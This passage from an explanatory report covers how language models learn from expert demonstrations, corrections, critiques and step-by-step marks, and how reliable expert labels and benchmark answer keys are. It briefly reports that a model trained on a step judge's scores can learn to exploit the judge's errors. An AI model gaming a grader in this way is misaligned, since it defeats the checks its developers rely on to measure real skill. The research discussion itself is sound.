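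A different solution is to use the expert's work as a hint. Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* that copying solutions unlike anything a model would write leads to superficial imitation. In their method, the model first tries each problem alone. If it fails, it tries again with the first part of the expert's solution, and it gets more of the solution in later rounds if it keeps failing. When a hint leads to a better answer, the model trains on that answer without the hint in the prompt.

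Suppose the model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts without a hint and 30% with one. Sixteen attempts without a hint have a 15% chance of producing at least one solution, but eight without and eight with a hint have a 95% chance. The expert's work helps the model find a solution, and the model then learns from that solution, which is written in its own words. The method needs a task whose solutions can be checked, so it doesn't yet work for tasks like writing a legal memo.

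Phan et al. and Miao et al. differ on how to use the expert's text for the hardest problems. RASFT gives it the most weight there because the model has no successful attempts of its own. The hint method avoids copying it because the expert's solution to these problems is likely to be furthest from the model's own.

### When skill carried over

In these experiments, the starting model usually mattered most. Fine-tuning worked best when the model could already do parts of the task, as the gap between Qwen and Llama in mathematics shows. Before deciding which demonstrations to buy, a developer would therefore benefit from measuring how often the model succeeds over many attempts. If it succeeds occasionally, a small, carefully chosen dataset may be enough. If it never succeeds, the demonstrations will have to supply more of the skill.

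The demonstrations also needed to show a method the model could use. Traces with false starts and wrong answers could teach such a method, while polished solutions sometimes made a model worse. If something that might change in use stayed the same throughout training, the model learned to ignore it. A model often learned more from solutions close to its own way of working than from a stronger teacher's.

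Human experts find this last condition hard to meet. Most of the successful demonstrations came from other models, often ones that had been trained on similar tasks with reinforcement learning. People wrote most of the 1,000 examples in *LIMA*, but *LIMA* tested the resulting model mainly by asking people which answers they preferred. Human-written reasoning did poorly in the earlier test with former mathematics competitors.

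## What do expert corrections add to finished examples?

When an expert corrects a model's draft instead of writing a new one, most of the text stays in the model's own words, and models seem to learn most easily from such text. The correction also shows which part of the draft was wrong and what would have been acceptable instead, and a comment may explain why. Experiments suggest that this extra information can help a model both judge work and do it. But few of these experiments compare corrections with finished examples by the same experts, so it is often unclear how much the corrections contributed.

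### One bug fix in three forms

In the earlier example of the online shop's code, the reviewer changed the junior colleague's 0 to `None` and commented that unrated is different from badly rated.

If a developer stores only the reviewer's version, that version is an ordinary demonstration. The record doesn't show that 0 is a mistake or that anyone was tempted to make it.

With the faulty version as well, the developer can train the model to prefer one version to the other. The two are identical until the last token, so when training compares their log-probabilities, everything before that token cancels:

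$$\log \pi_\theta(\text{repaired}) - \log \pi_\theta(\text{faulty}) = \log 0.3 - \log 0.6 \approx -0.69$$

The result is negative because the model still favours the mistake. Training that raises this number affects only the choice between `None` and `0`. In ordinary fine-tuning, an unusual word in the programmer's comment could influence training more than that choice does, but here the word cancels out, as does everything else the versions share.

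A model could still learn either of two lessons from the pair, and only the reviewer's comment distinguishes them. The first is that functions should return `None` for an empty list, which would break the library's late-fee program, where a borrower with no fees owes 0. The second is that a missing value is different from a low one, which gives the right answer in both programs.

Research on code review suggests that comments resolve this kind of ambiguity. Some early systems learned to revise submitted code without seeing any comment, although the same code could legitimately be revised in many ways. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) reports that models did better when they could read the reviewer's comment. Those models also received a comment with each new piece of code, so they learned to follow a reviewer's reasons without learning to come up with their own.

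### Writers' edits

The best-known collection of edits to AI prose is LAMP, described in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024). Eighteen writers edited 1,057 AI-written paragraphs for it, making about eight changes to each. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu used 1,000 before-and-after pairs from LAMP to train models to judge writing quality. The models learned to pick the better of two paragraphs, to score a single paragraph from 1 to 10, or both.

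Their best judge, built on a fairly small model, picked the better text 74.3% of the time on average across five test sets. OpenAI's o3, a much larger reasoning model, scored 64.3%, and GPT-4o scored 40.9%, which is below chance. General models often preferred AI prose to human prose.

Much of the trained judge's lead came from recognizing AI prose. On one test set, it was right 99.8% of the time, but so was a commercial AI detector that wasn't trained to judge quality. Without that set, the judge's average falls to 67.9% and o3's to 63.5%. When people had written both passages, the judge scored 67.3%, the same as GPT-4o with five examples in its prompt.

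The researchers also tested what explanations add to before-and-after pairs. The writers hadn't explained their edits, so the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet do it, using a few explanations by professional writers as examples. Adding these explanations to the training input raised the average score of a judge based on Llama 3.1 from 57.6% to 70.2%. The judge's score rose by only 3 points on new LAMP pairs but by 35 on a set of much longer texts, so the explanations may have helped it apply what it had learned to unfamiliar material.

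Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama to edit as the writers had, by listing weak passages and replacing them with rewrites. For each of 100 drafts, a model produced 20 edited versions, and the judge discarded any that it scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a randomly chosen edit and the edit the judge scored highest. The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the draft 2.26. Most of the improvement came from the judge's selection, so in this case the models seem to have learned judgment from the corrections better than writing.

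But the corrections taught only part of that judgment. Every training paragraph had started as AI prose, so the training data contained no outstanding writing. Before comparing models with prizewinning authors, the researchers added 180 published paragraphs to the data and gave them high scores. A correction shows how to make a particular draft acceptable, but the result may be far from the best way to do the task.

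#### Learning from finished books

Finished examples did surprisingly well in a related experiment. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts and paired each with a machine-written description of its content. Each copy then wrote a new excerpt in its author's style. Writers from leading American creative writing programmes wrote excerpts from the same brief, and readers compared the results without knowing who wrote them.

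Readers from those programmes preferred the fine-tuned models' writing about 58% of the time, and other college-educated readers did so about 70% of the time. When models had only a prompt with 20 sample excerpts, readers from the programmes strongly preferred the human writers.

The experiment used only 30 model-written excerpts of up to 450 words. The human competitors were also imitating the authors, so the result doesn't show that a model outperformed its demonstrators. But fine-tuning on finished books removed many of the clichés that writers had to cut from AI prose in LAMP. Neither experiment also trained a model on the other kind of data, so they don't show whether a model learns more from 1,000 edits than from the 1,000 polished paragraphs that result from them.

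### Marking each step

An expert can also show where work goes wrong without repairing it. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues had people mark each step of model-written solutions to math problems. Training on such marks produces a *process reward model*, which scores individual steps.

Human marking is expensive, so others automated it. A common method has a model finish the solution eight times from a given step, and counts the step as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. This measures whether the solution can still succeed, not whether the step is right. If a solution contains "7 × 8 = 54" but the model uses 56 in the next line and reaches the right answer, the false step is counted as correct.

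*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared judges trained on marks from different sources. In one test, each judge had to find the first error in a solution or confirm that there was none. In the other, it had to choose among eight solutions.

| Source of the marks | Training examples | Score for finding errors | Correct answers when choosing |
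|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model reading each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Attempts to finish the solution | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The judge trained on human marks found errors better than the other two, with less than a third as much data. Although people had marked only solutions to one set of competition problems, this judge also did better on two harder sets. It still located the first error in only 30% of the faulty solutions to the hardest problems.

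It was also the worst of the three at choosing answers, and all three did worse than taking the most common of the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. Models often reach right answers through faulty steps, so a judge that tolerates such steps can do well on this test. The study compared kinds of marks and didn't test whether the same experts would have taught more by writing their own solutions.

Step marking is still in use, though machines now produce most of the marks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, says the central challenge is getting reliable marks without exhaustive human work. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained mainly on a step judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's errors. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) uses the scores more modestly, to find the lowest-scoring step in an attempt and have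 the model start again from there.

### Training on critiques

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models to criticise answers instead of writing them. They took 50,000 questions with answers from educational websites, mostly in mathematics, and had GPT-4o critique each answer. GPT-4o judged about 44% of the answers wrong. The models learned to predict the critique from the question and answer, but in the tests they were given only a question and had to answer it.

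The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Training data | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Original answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

The last two rows make the fairest comparison because the same teacher wrote both the critiques and the answers. All three models learned more from critiques than from answers, and the advantage did not depend on the critiques' length. When Wang and colleagues limited the critiques to about the length of ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-Math still scored 55.2%. The critiques helped even though about a fifth of a sample of 50 contained inaccuracies.

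Wang and colleagues believe that looking for errors leads to deeper understanding. A simpler explanation is that a critique may contain more usable reasoning than a finished answer, because the critic checks the steps of an argument in writing. If so, the benefit would depend heavily on how fully the critic explains each error. A human expert might write only "sign error in line 3", and the study had no human critics to compare with GPT-4o.

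The critic's ability also matters. With critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-Math scored 52.0%. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) compared training a model on its own critiques with training it on those of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Both versions solved 23.3% of the 2024 AIME problems at first. After one round of self-correction, the version trained on its own critiques reached 33.3% and the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's critiques reached 40.0%, a difference of two problems.

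### Code reviews and the decision to merge

Public software projects have a huge supply of human critiques because reviewers comment on proposed changes before accepting them. *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (2026) argues that training on these comments usually teaches a model to reproduce their surface form. Each training example contains only a few lines of code, but the reviewer may have been thinking about something elsewhere in the project. Without that information, the model uses common phrases to write fluent comments that have little connection to the code.

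Researchers have tried to tie review comments more closely to their effects. *Sphinx* (2026) replaces human comments, which vary widely in relevance and clarity, with machine-written ones based on the differences between a model's version of a change and the version the project accepted. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which comments can be scored by whether they lead to a correct fix. These approaches address how well a model reviews code, but leave open whether reviews would teach it to write better code than it would learn to write from the accepted changes alone.

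Reviewers know much more than whether code works. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests, though the models, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback.

The FrontierCode benchmark turns such objections into explicit criteria. Maintainers identify *blockers*, which are faults that would stop them from merging a change. Any change with a blocker scores zero. Maintainers also list lesser points of quality, which affect the scores of changes without blockers.

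In one of Cognition's examples, the task is to write a function that every warning message in a program must go through. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and the rest directly to the error output. Users would see the same text either way, but if someone later redirected the function's output, only the first line would move, so this was a blocker. Running the program would not reveal the problem, but a reviewer could explain it in a sentence.

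FrontierCode also uses the faulty code. It runs the model's own tests on that code and requires them to fail, because a test that passes both before and after the repair doesn't detect the bug.

When Cognition introduced FrontierCode in June 2026, the best model it tested, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks but only 13.4% on the 50 hardest. The benchmark can't show whether training on corrections would help, because it compares finished models whose training differs in many other ways.

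### Correcting the model's own attempts

A correction is most useful when it fixes a mistake the model is likely to make. Correcting a model that wrongly writes `0` after `return` six times in ten will change its behaviour, but correcting a mistake it makes once in 10,000 attempts will change very little. Someone else's faulty work may contain mostly mistakes that the model rarely makes, which is one reason DAgger collects expert answers for situations the learner itself has reached.

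Critique fine-tuning appears to be an exception. Qwen2.5-Math scored 55.1% when trained on critiques of its own answers and 57.1% when trained on critiques of answers from the web. But this method trains a model to critique answers it reads, and doesn't directly change the choices that led to those answers.

*On-policy distillation* does change those choices. The model in training, called the student, attempts a problem, and a stronger model, the teacher, scores every token of the attempt. In the version that Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes, the score for a token $y_t$ is

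$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the student writes `return 0`, having given `0` a probability of 0.6, and the teacher gives `0` a probability of 0.1. The score is $\log 0.1 - \log 0.6$, or about −1.79, so training makes `0` less likely. If the student had written `None`, which it gave a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gave 0.85, the score would have been about +1.04. Tokens to which the two models give similar probabilities score close to zero.

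These scores can point to the source of an error. In one example, a student treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher penalized the phrases that began this line of thought but not the wrong answer at the end, because that answer followed predictably from what the student had already written.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, reports that the method also takes little compute. It cites results from Qwen's developers, who used 1,800 hours of processor time to raise a model's AIME score from 55.0% to 74.4%. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours and reached 67.6%. In its own replication, the company improved a model from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. By extending a trend rather than completing a run, it estimated that ordinary fine-tuning would need about two million prompts in total.

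In both cases the student had already learned from many finished solutions. It needs to learn from them first because the teacher can only score what the student writes.

These results don't measure the value of human corrections, because a human expert can't supply a probability for every token. The teacher may also matter less than the method's name suggests. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* finds that the teacher's scores are very noisy, because the student's attempts are unlike anything the teacher would write. It attributes the improvement mainly to suppressing low-probability tokens, much as a low sampling temperature does.

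#### Making corrections out of demonstrations

A developer with only finished examples can use them to correct a model's own attempts. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. The model first attempts a problem without help. A copy of the model then receives an expert's solution and acts as the teacher, and training moves the unaided model's token probabilities towards the copy's.

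On tasks that required choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% unaided and 100% when given the demonstrations, so the aided copy could teach the unaided one a lot. Training the unaided copy on its own attempts, as scored by the aided copy, worked better than ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations. It also worked better than fine-tuning on solutions that the aided copy had written, which suggests that part of the benefit came from using the unaided copy's own attempts.

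The difference was especially large when the demonstrations left out the reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 31.2% on a set of medical questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on short answers lowered the score to 23.5% and shortened the model's reasoning. Self-distillation from the same data instead raised the score to 43.7% and kept most of the reasoning.

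The method took about four times as long as fine-tuning. A model with three billion parameters was too weak to make good use of the demonstrations and did worse with the method than with fine-tuning, but the method's advantage grew to seven points at 14 billion parameters. Some student models also began answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." when they had no text, because their teacher had been given one.

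#### A teacher that knows the answer

That odd habit is a mild case of a broader problem. A teacher who has seen the solution may correct a student in ways that make sense only to someone who has seen it. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found that self-distillation from full solutions lowered the average score of each of the five reasoning models they tested on competition mathematics, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points.

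To find the cause, they trained the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, with different teachers.

| Teacher | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Larger model that had not seen the solution | 39.2% |
| Larger model that had seen the solution | 35.0% |
| The same model after seeing the solution | 30.8% |

A teacher given the solution has little need to hesitate, so it gave low scores to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often mark a change of approach. The larger teacher favoured these words when it wasn't given the solution. Students trained by teachers with the solution checked and reconsidered their work less often, even though the students didn't have the solution and needed to do so. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm.

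Shenfeld and colleagues' medical result seems to contradict this, since it came from a similar kind of model. The results may differ because the tasks required different amounts of searching. Kaur and colleagues found little or no harm when they limited answers to between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and the medical answers averaged about 4,200. The losses appeared when models could write more than 30,000 tokens, where reconsidering an approach is more likely to help.

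Human experts may cause the same problem. A reviewer who knows where a bug is could delete a programmer's checks of other parts of the code as a waste of time, even though a programmer who didn't know where the bug was would have been right to check them.

### When corrections teach the wrong lesson

A correction can remove a symptom without fixing its cause. Suppose the reviewer had changed the shop's product page so that it no longer requested ratings for unrated products. The page would stop crashing, and the before-and-after pair would look as convincing as the real repair. But the function would still fail on every other page that used it, and a model trained on many such pairs would learn to patch code wherever an error message appeared.

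Corrections also reflect the reviewer's habits. If a reviewer renames variables in every change but finds a serious fault in only one in fifty, most of the corrections will be about names. Those corrections will also be easy to predict, so a model can reduce its loss faster by learning the reviewer's taste than by learning to find serious faults. Developers can separate taste from serious faults if reviewers record which objections would have blocked the change, as FrontierCode's maintainers do.

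Errors the expert didn't notice are the hardest to deal with. Suppose a draft has five faults and an editor has a 60% chance of catching each. On average, two will remain in the corrected version, and fine-tuning on that version teaches the model to reproduce them as expert work. Training that compares the two versions does less damage, because faults that appear in both largely cancel. Step marking can do more damage, because a reader who misses the error in a false step will mark it as correct, and the learned judge will then reward it.

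## How far can expert labels be trusted?

Expert labels can pass mistakes on to a model, just as an editor's draft passes on the faults the editor missed. How much harm a mistake does depends on why the expert made it. If one expert slips, others can outvote them, but adding experts doesn't correct a mistake that the whole field shares. Experts also sometimes disagree without anyone being wrong, because they want different things from the work.

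### Slips, shared mistakes and differences of taste

If reviewers comparing two bug fixes are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority verdict will be right 84% of the time with five reviewers and 98% with 25.

Suppose each reviewer answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, any two reviewers agree 58% of the time, and a majority vote among many reviewers is more accurate than a single reviewer. If their only errors come from a textbook they all learned from, they always agree, and a majority vote is still right only 70% of the time. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless there is reason to think the errors are independent.

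Most panels fall somewhere in between. If each expert's score has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error in the average of $n$ scores has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Averaging labels from more experts reduces the errors that are independent between experts, but not the errors they share. If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, the average of even an unlimited number of experts is only about as accurate as the average of three or four whose errors are independent.

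Differences of taste need to be treated separately from mistakes. A maintainer who cares most about speed and one who cares most about readable code can rank two working fixes differently. A majority vote records which preference is more common among the people the developer hired, and a model trained on the result will learn that preference as if it were quality.

A label stored as "first better than second" doesn't show which of these causes applies. One way to find out is to listen to experts argue about their verdicts.

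### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a test of whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Nobody can quickly check such a proposal, so the test uses experienced researchers' preferences as its answer key.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). Four researchers scored each set of three proposals and rated their own confidence. They then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. The two pairs didn't confer, so one pair's scores could be used to check the other's. Each researcher spent about ten minutes per proposal in total.

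The table shows how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal when comparing proposals that answered the same question. Random choices would match 50% of the time.

| Judgments kept | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Weak confidence | 56% | 46% |
| Medium confidence | 49% | 42% |
| Strong confidence | 59% | 68% |
| Strong confidence, scores at least two points apart | 46% | 83% |

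Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, and confidence alone raised it only slightly. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments that researchers still felt strongly about after discussing them. That left 58 of the 285 comparisons. One researcher supplied 30 of them, and that researcher's agreement rate rose only from 59% to 62%. The 83% in the bottom row comes from just 18 comparisons.

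Discussion seems to do more than cancel out careless mistakes. Averaging confident scores from before the discussion with the discussion partner's scores gave 57% agreement, no better than without averaging. Recordings of the discussions suggest why. Another model, Claude Fable 5, sorted 129 disagreements by main cause.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
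| Different weight given to importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Two researchers who disagree can quickly clear up a misreading by talking, or one can tell the other about an earlier paper. Talking can't settle how much novelty should count, because that is a matter of taste. If they have different expectations about a technique, they disagree about facts, but only an experiment can show who is right. A list of their disagreements leaves out any mistaken expectation they shared, because it would have made them agree.

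#### From 68% to 77%

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. To get enough pairs, they included those whose proposals answered different questions. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances, because one had appeared in 40 of the 166 candidate pairs. This left 92 pairs.

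On the 85 pairs where other researchers' scores weren't tied, those scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. For most pairs, nobody outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so this figure often comes from comparing one person's score for the first with another person's score for the second. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both. After removing the four most common proposals, agreement was about 70% on the remaining 52 pairs.

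These figures describe clear cases, and the filters removed much of what makes research proposals hard to judge. In one recorded discussion, a researcher defended a plan to check whether attacks on a model's safeguards leave traces, calling it a simple first step that somebody should take. The other researcher, who had reported only weak confidence at the start, found it unoriginal. They agreed to disagree, and the first researcher eventually gave the plan the same score as the competing plan. Disputes over whether a modest but useful project is worth doing will rarely produce a confident two-point gap.

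The filters also left four of the ten researchers with no labels in the benchmark. Three others supplied 79 of the 92 labels, and one of those three supplied 38. To do well, a model has to match the judgments of a few people who give confident, widely spaced scores. Some models seemed to adapt to this when shown examples of the researchers' earlier verdicts. One model described a researcher as a "conservative scorer" who disliked synthetic data, and used that description to predict the verdict.

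#### How the models did

Of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, Fable 5 did best, matching 60% of the labels. Kimi K3 matched 59%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the ranking means little. If 19 models guessed independently, the best score would be around 60% about four times in ten.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it rose by the same amount when the model scored each proposal separately. When it could see the research questions, it matched 69% of the labels on pairs that answered different questions, but only 31% on pairs that answered the same one. On same-question pairs, models often chose the proposal that answered the question more directly, although they were instructed not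 to. Hiding the question improved five leading models' scores on these pairs by an average of 17 points, so part of what looks like poor taste was a failure to follow the grading instructions.

The 60% and 77% figures also aren't directly comparable, because the researchers had talked to a colleague and the benchmark kept only their most confident verdicts, while the models worked alone. Before they talked, the researchers agreed with each other barely more often than chance.

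Newer models weren't reliably better than older ones. Claude Opus 5, the most recent of the 19, matched 51% of the labels, while Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest, matched 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 41%, which is below chance. A model that reliably scored below chance would be detecting something that matters to the researchers and choosing the opposite, which is a different fault from having no judgment. But 92 pairs are far too few to distinguish a modest reversal from chance.

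### What would a perfect judge score?

If human judges agree only 77% of the time, a model with perfect judgment would also disagree with many of the labels. The simplest way to estimate how many is to assume that every pair has a right answer, and that two judges each find it with probability $q$, independently of one another. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.77$$

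Solving this gives

$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2 \times 0.77 - 1}}{2} \approx 0.87$$

Under these assumptions, the labels are right 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would match only 87% of them. The same formula gives a judge's accuracy as 80% when two judges agree 68% of the time, and as 62% when they agree 53% of the time.

Label error also changes what a model's score means. If 87% of labels are right, a model with accuracy $a$ matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $0.87a + 0.13(1-a)$. Fable 5's 60% would therefore correspond to an accuracy of about 64%, with a margin of error from 50% to 77%. A typical researcher and a perfect judge would score ten points apart on the benchmark, about the same as the margin of error, so it would be hard to tell from TASTE whether a model had become much better than the researchers.

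But TASTE may not meet the assumptions. The researcher who supplied a label had strong confidence and saw a wide gap, while those who checked it could have any level of confidence. Some pairs are probably much easier than others. Researchers in a small field read the same papers and may share the same mistakes. Each of the following situations would produce 77% agreement.

| Situation | Labels a perfect judge would match |
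|---|---|
| Equal judges, independent errors, all pairs equally hard | 87% |
| The same, but the checking researchers are only 80% accurate | 95% |
| 54% of pairs are obvious and the rest are coin tosses | 77% |
| All judges are wrong together on a fifth of pairs and err independently on the rest | 66% |

In the last situation, a perfect judge would match fewer labels than the researchers do because it wouldn't share their mistakes, so it would look worse. The agreement rate doesn't show which situation holds. If experts also differ in taste, some pairs have no right answer, and the idea of a perfect judge makes no sense for them.

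Scoring by results avoids the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code so that the test didn't depend on coding skill. The score measured how much computing the model needed to match the best attempt by a human expert on the same problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

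This is consistent with TASTE, because choosing experiments for a fixed problem is a different skill from choosing which problem to work on. The model could also learn from each result before planning the next experiment.

### Errors in answer keys

Some benchmarks have definite answers, which can be checked for mistakes. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, written by experts from many fields. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, compared the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions with published research. It estimated that the research directly contradicted 29% of them, give or take about four percentage points. The exam's organizers later estimated expert disagreement at around 18% for questions in chemistry, biology and health.

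One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element that physicists have made only a few atoms at a time. FutureHouse objected that oganesson may be neither a gas nor noble, because theory predicts it would be a reactive solid.

The organizers probably made such errors more common by accepting only questions that leading models got wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong official answers, and models correctly answer 90% of the other 950. The filter removes 855 good questions and keeps 95. It also keeps all 50 faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, so the error rate rises from 5% to 34%.

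A similar problem affects SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark for which the METR maintainers often rejected fixes that passed the tests. "Verified" refers to a 2024 check in which OpenAI had 93 software developers screen the problems, with three reviewing each one. All 500 problems in the benchmark passed that check. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of them that its models often failed, and reported serious faults in 59.4%. Of the audited problems, 35.5% had tests that required a particular way of writing the fix, and another 18.8% had tests that checked for features the problem description didn't mention.

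That comes to 82 faulty problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark. Having three reviewers per problem didn't prevent this, perhaps because all three had the official fix in mind and didn't think of others that the tests would reject. Models produced those other fixes over hundreds of attempts.

### Judging the same work twice

When work has no official answer, researchers can still measure how often two independent experts agree about it. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, experienced professionals compared finished work from their own field without knowing whether a person or a model had made it. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

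Noise in expert labels makes a weak judge look closer to a good one than it is. Experts agree with each other 71% of the time, and the automated grader agrees with an expert 66% of the time, a gap of five points. If errors are independent, these rates imply that each expert is right about 82% of the time and the grader about 75%, a gap of seven points. These estimates are approximate because graders could also declare a tie.

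#### Peer review

The best-known experiments of this kind come from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In 2014, its organizers sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In a larger repeat in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23% of submissions, and the organizers again concluded that about half of the list of accepted papers would change if they reran the process.

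The two committees agreed on 74% of the papers. Both rejected most papers, so they would have agreed on 61% even if each had chosen at random with the same acceptance rate.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) compared the 2014 scores with the papers' later citation counts. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores did not correlate with citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not the best ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of a paper's value, but they can be used to test whether reviewers' verdicts predict a later outcome, which agreement between reviewers can't show.

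#### Soundness with and without the results

Reviewers may also have judged something different from what their scores are used to label. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can spot flawed research plans. The researchers collected papers submitted to ICLR, another machine learning conference, and used a model to extract each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments without the results. They labelled these proposals with the reviewers' soundness scores for the papers. To reduce noise, they kept only papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and close to agreement, and dropped those with middling scores. They started with 35,209 submissions and ended with 1,099 proposals.

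The reviewers, however, had read the whole paper, including the results. So Ho and colleagues also had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. The published accuracy figures imply that the researchers' labels matched the reviewers' on 260 proposals, or 80%, compared with about 56% expected by chance.

The new judges disagreed with the reviewers mostly about proposals the reviewers had rated highly. They called 50 of those 119 proposals unsound, but approved only 17 of the 208 that reviewers had rated poorly. Reviewers may have thought better of a design because they knew the experiment had worked, or the extracted plans may have left out details that would have reassured the new judges. The new judges may also have been stricter. One new verdict per proposal isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

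The choice of labels made almost no difference to the main finding that models approve far too many unsound proposals. On average, the 12 models approved 65.3% of the proposals marked unsound in the reviewers' labels and 64.8% of those marked unsound in the new ones. Noisy labels can still reveal a fault this large, but they are much less useful for deciding which of two similar models is better.

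Ho and colleagues also used a method that needs no expert verdict. They took 100 proposals with high soundness scores and altered them so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 had approved 77% of the originals but approved only 1% of the altered versions. These labels are reliable because whoever plants an error knows where it is. However, catching obvious planted errors is weak evidence that a model can catch the subtle ones that experts argue over.

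### When a model writes the expert's verdict

Some expert labels may not come from experts. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated that language models had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in recent peer reviews for several AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. For ICLR 2026, Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that models had written 21% of the reviews in full.

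These figures describe volunteers reviewing for conferences. The public evidence on professionals hired to produce training data is mostly interviews, such as the one in which the retail specialist admitted she started using chatbots when she had less time for each task. Paid experts may have a stronger motive to take shortcuts, but their work may also be checked more closely.

Reviewers who take their verdicts from a model tend to make the same errors rather than independent ones, even if each verdict is no worse than a tired reviewer's. Two reviewers who ask the same chatbot will tend to agree, so a dataset builder who filters for agreement will keep their verdicts and discard those of two people who read the paper and reached different conclusions. SoundnessBench includes papers from ICLR 2026 and selects for agreement between reviewers, so this could have affected some of its labels.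 The fresh verdicts are a useful safeguard.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Experts can agree and still be wrong, so it helps to ask how they could have learned to judge correctly. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for documenting errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of firefighters and nurses, tried to settle their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only when the situation contains regular signs that predict what will happen and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback on earlier judgments.

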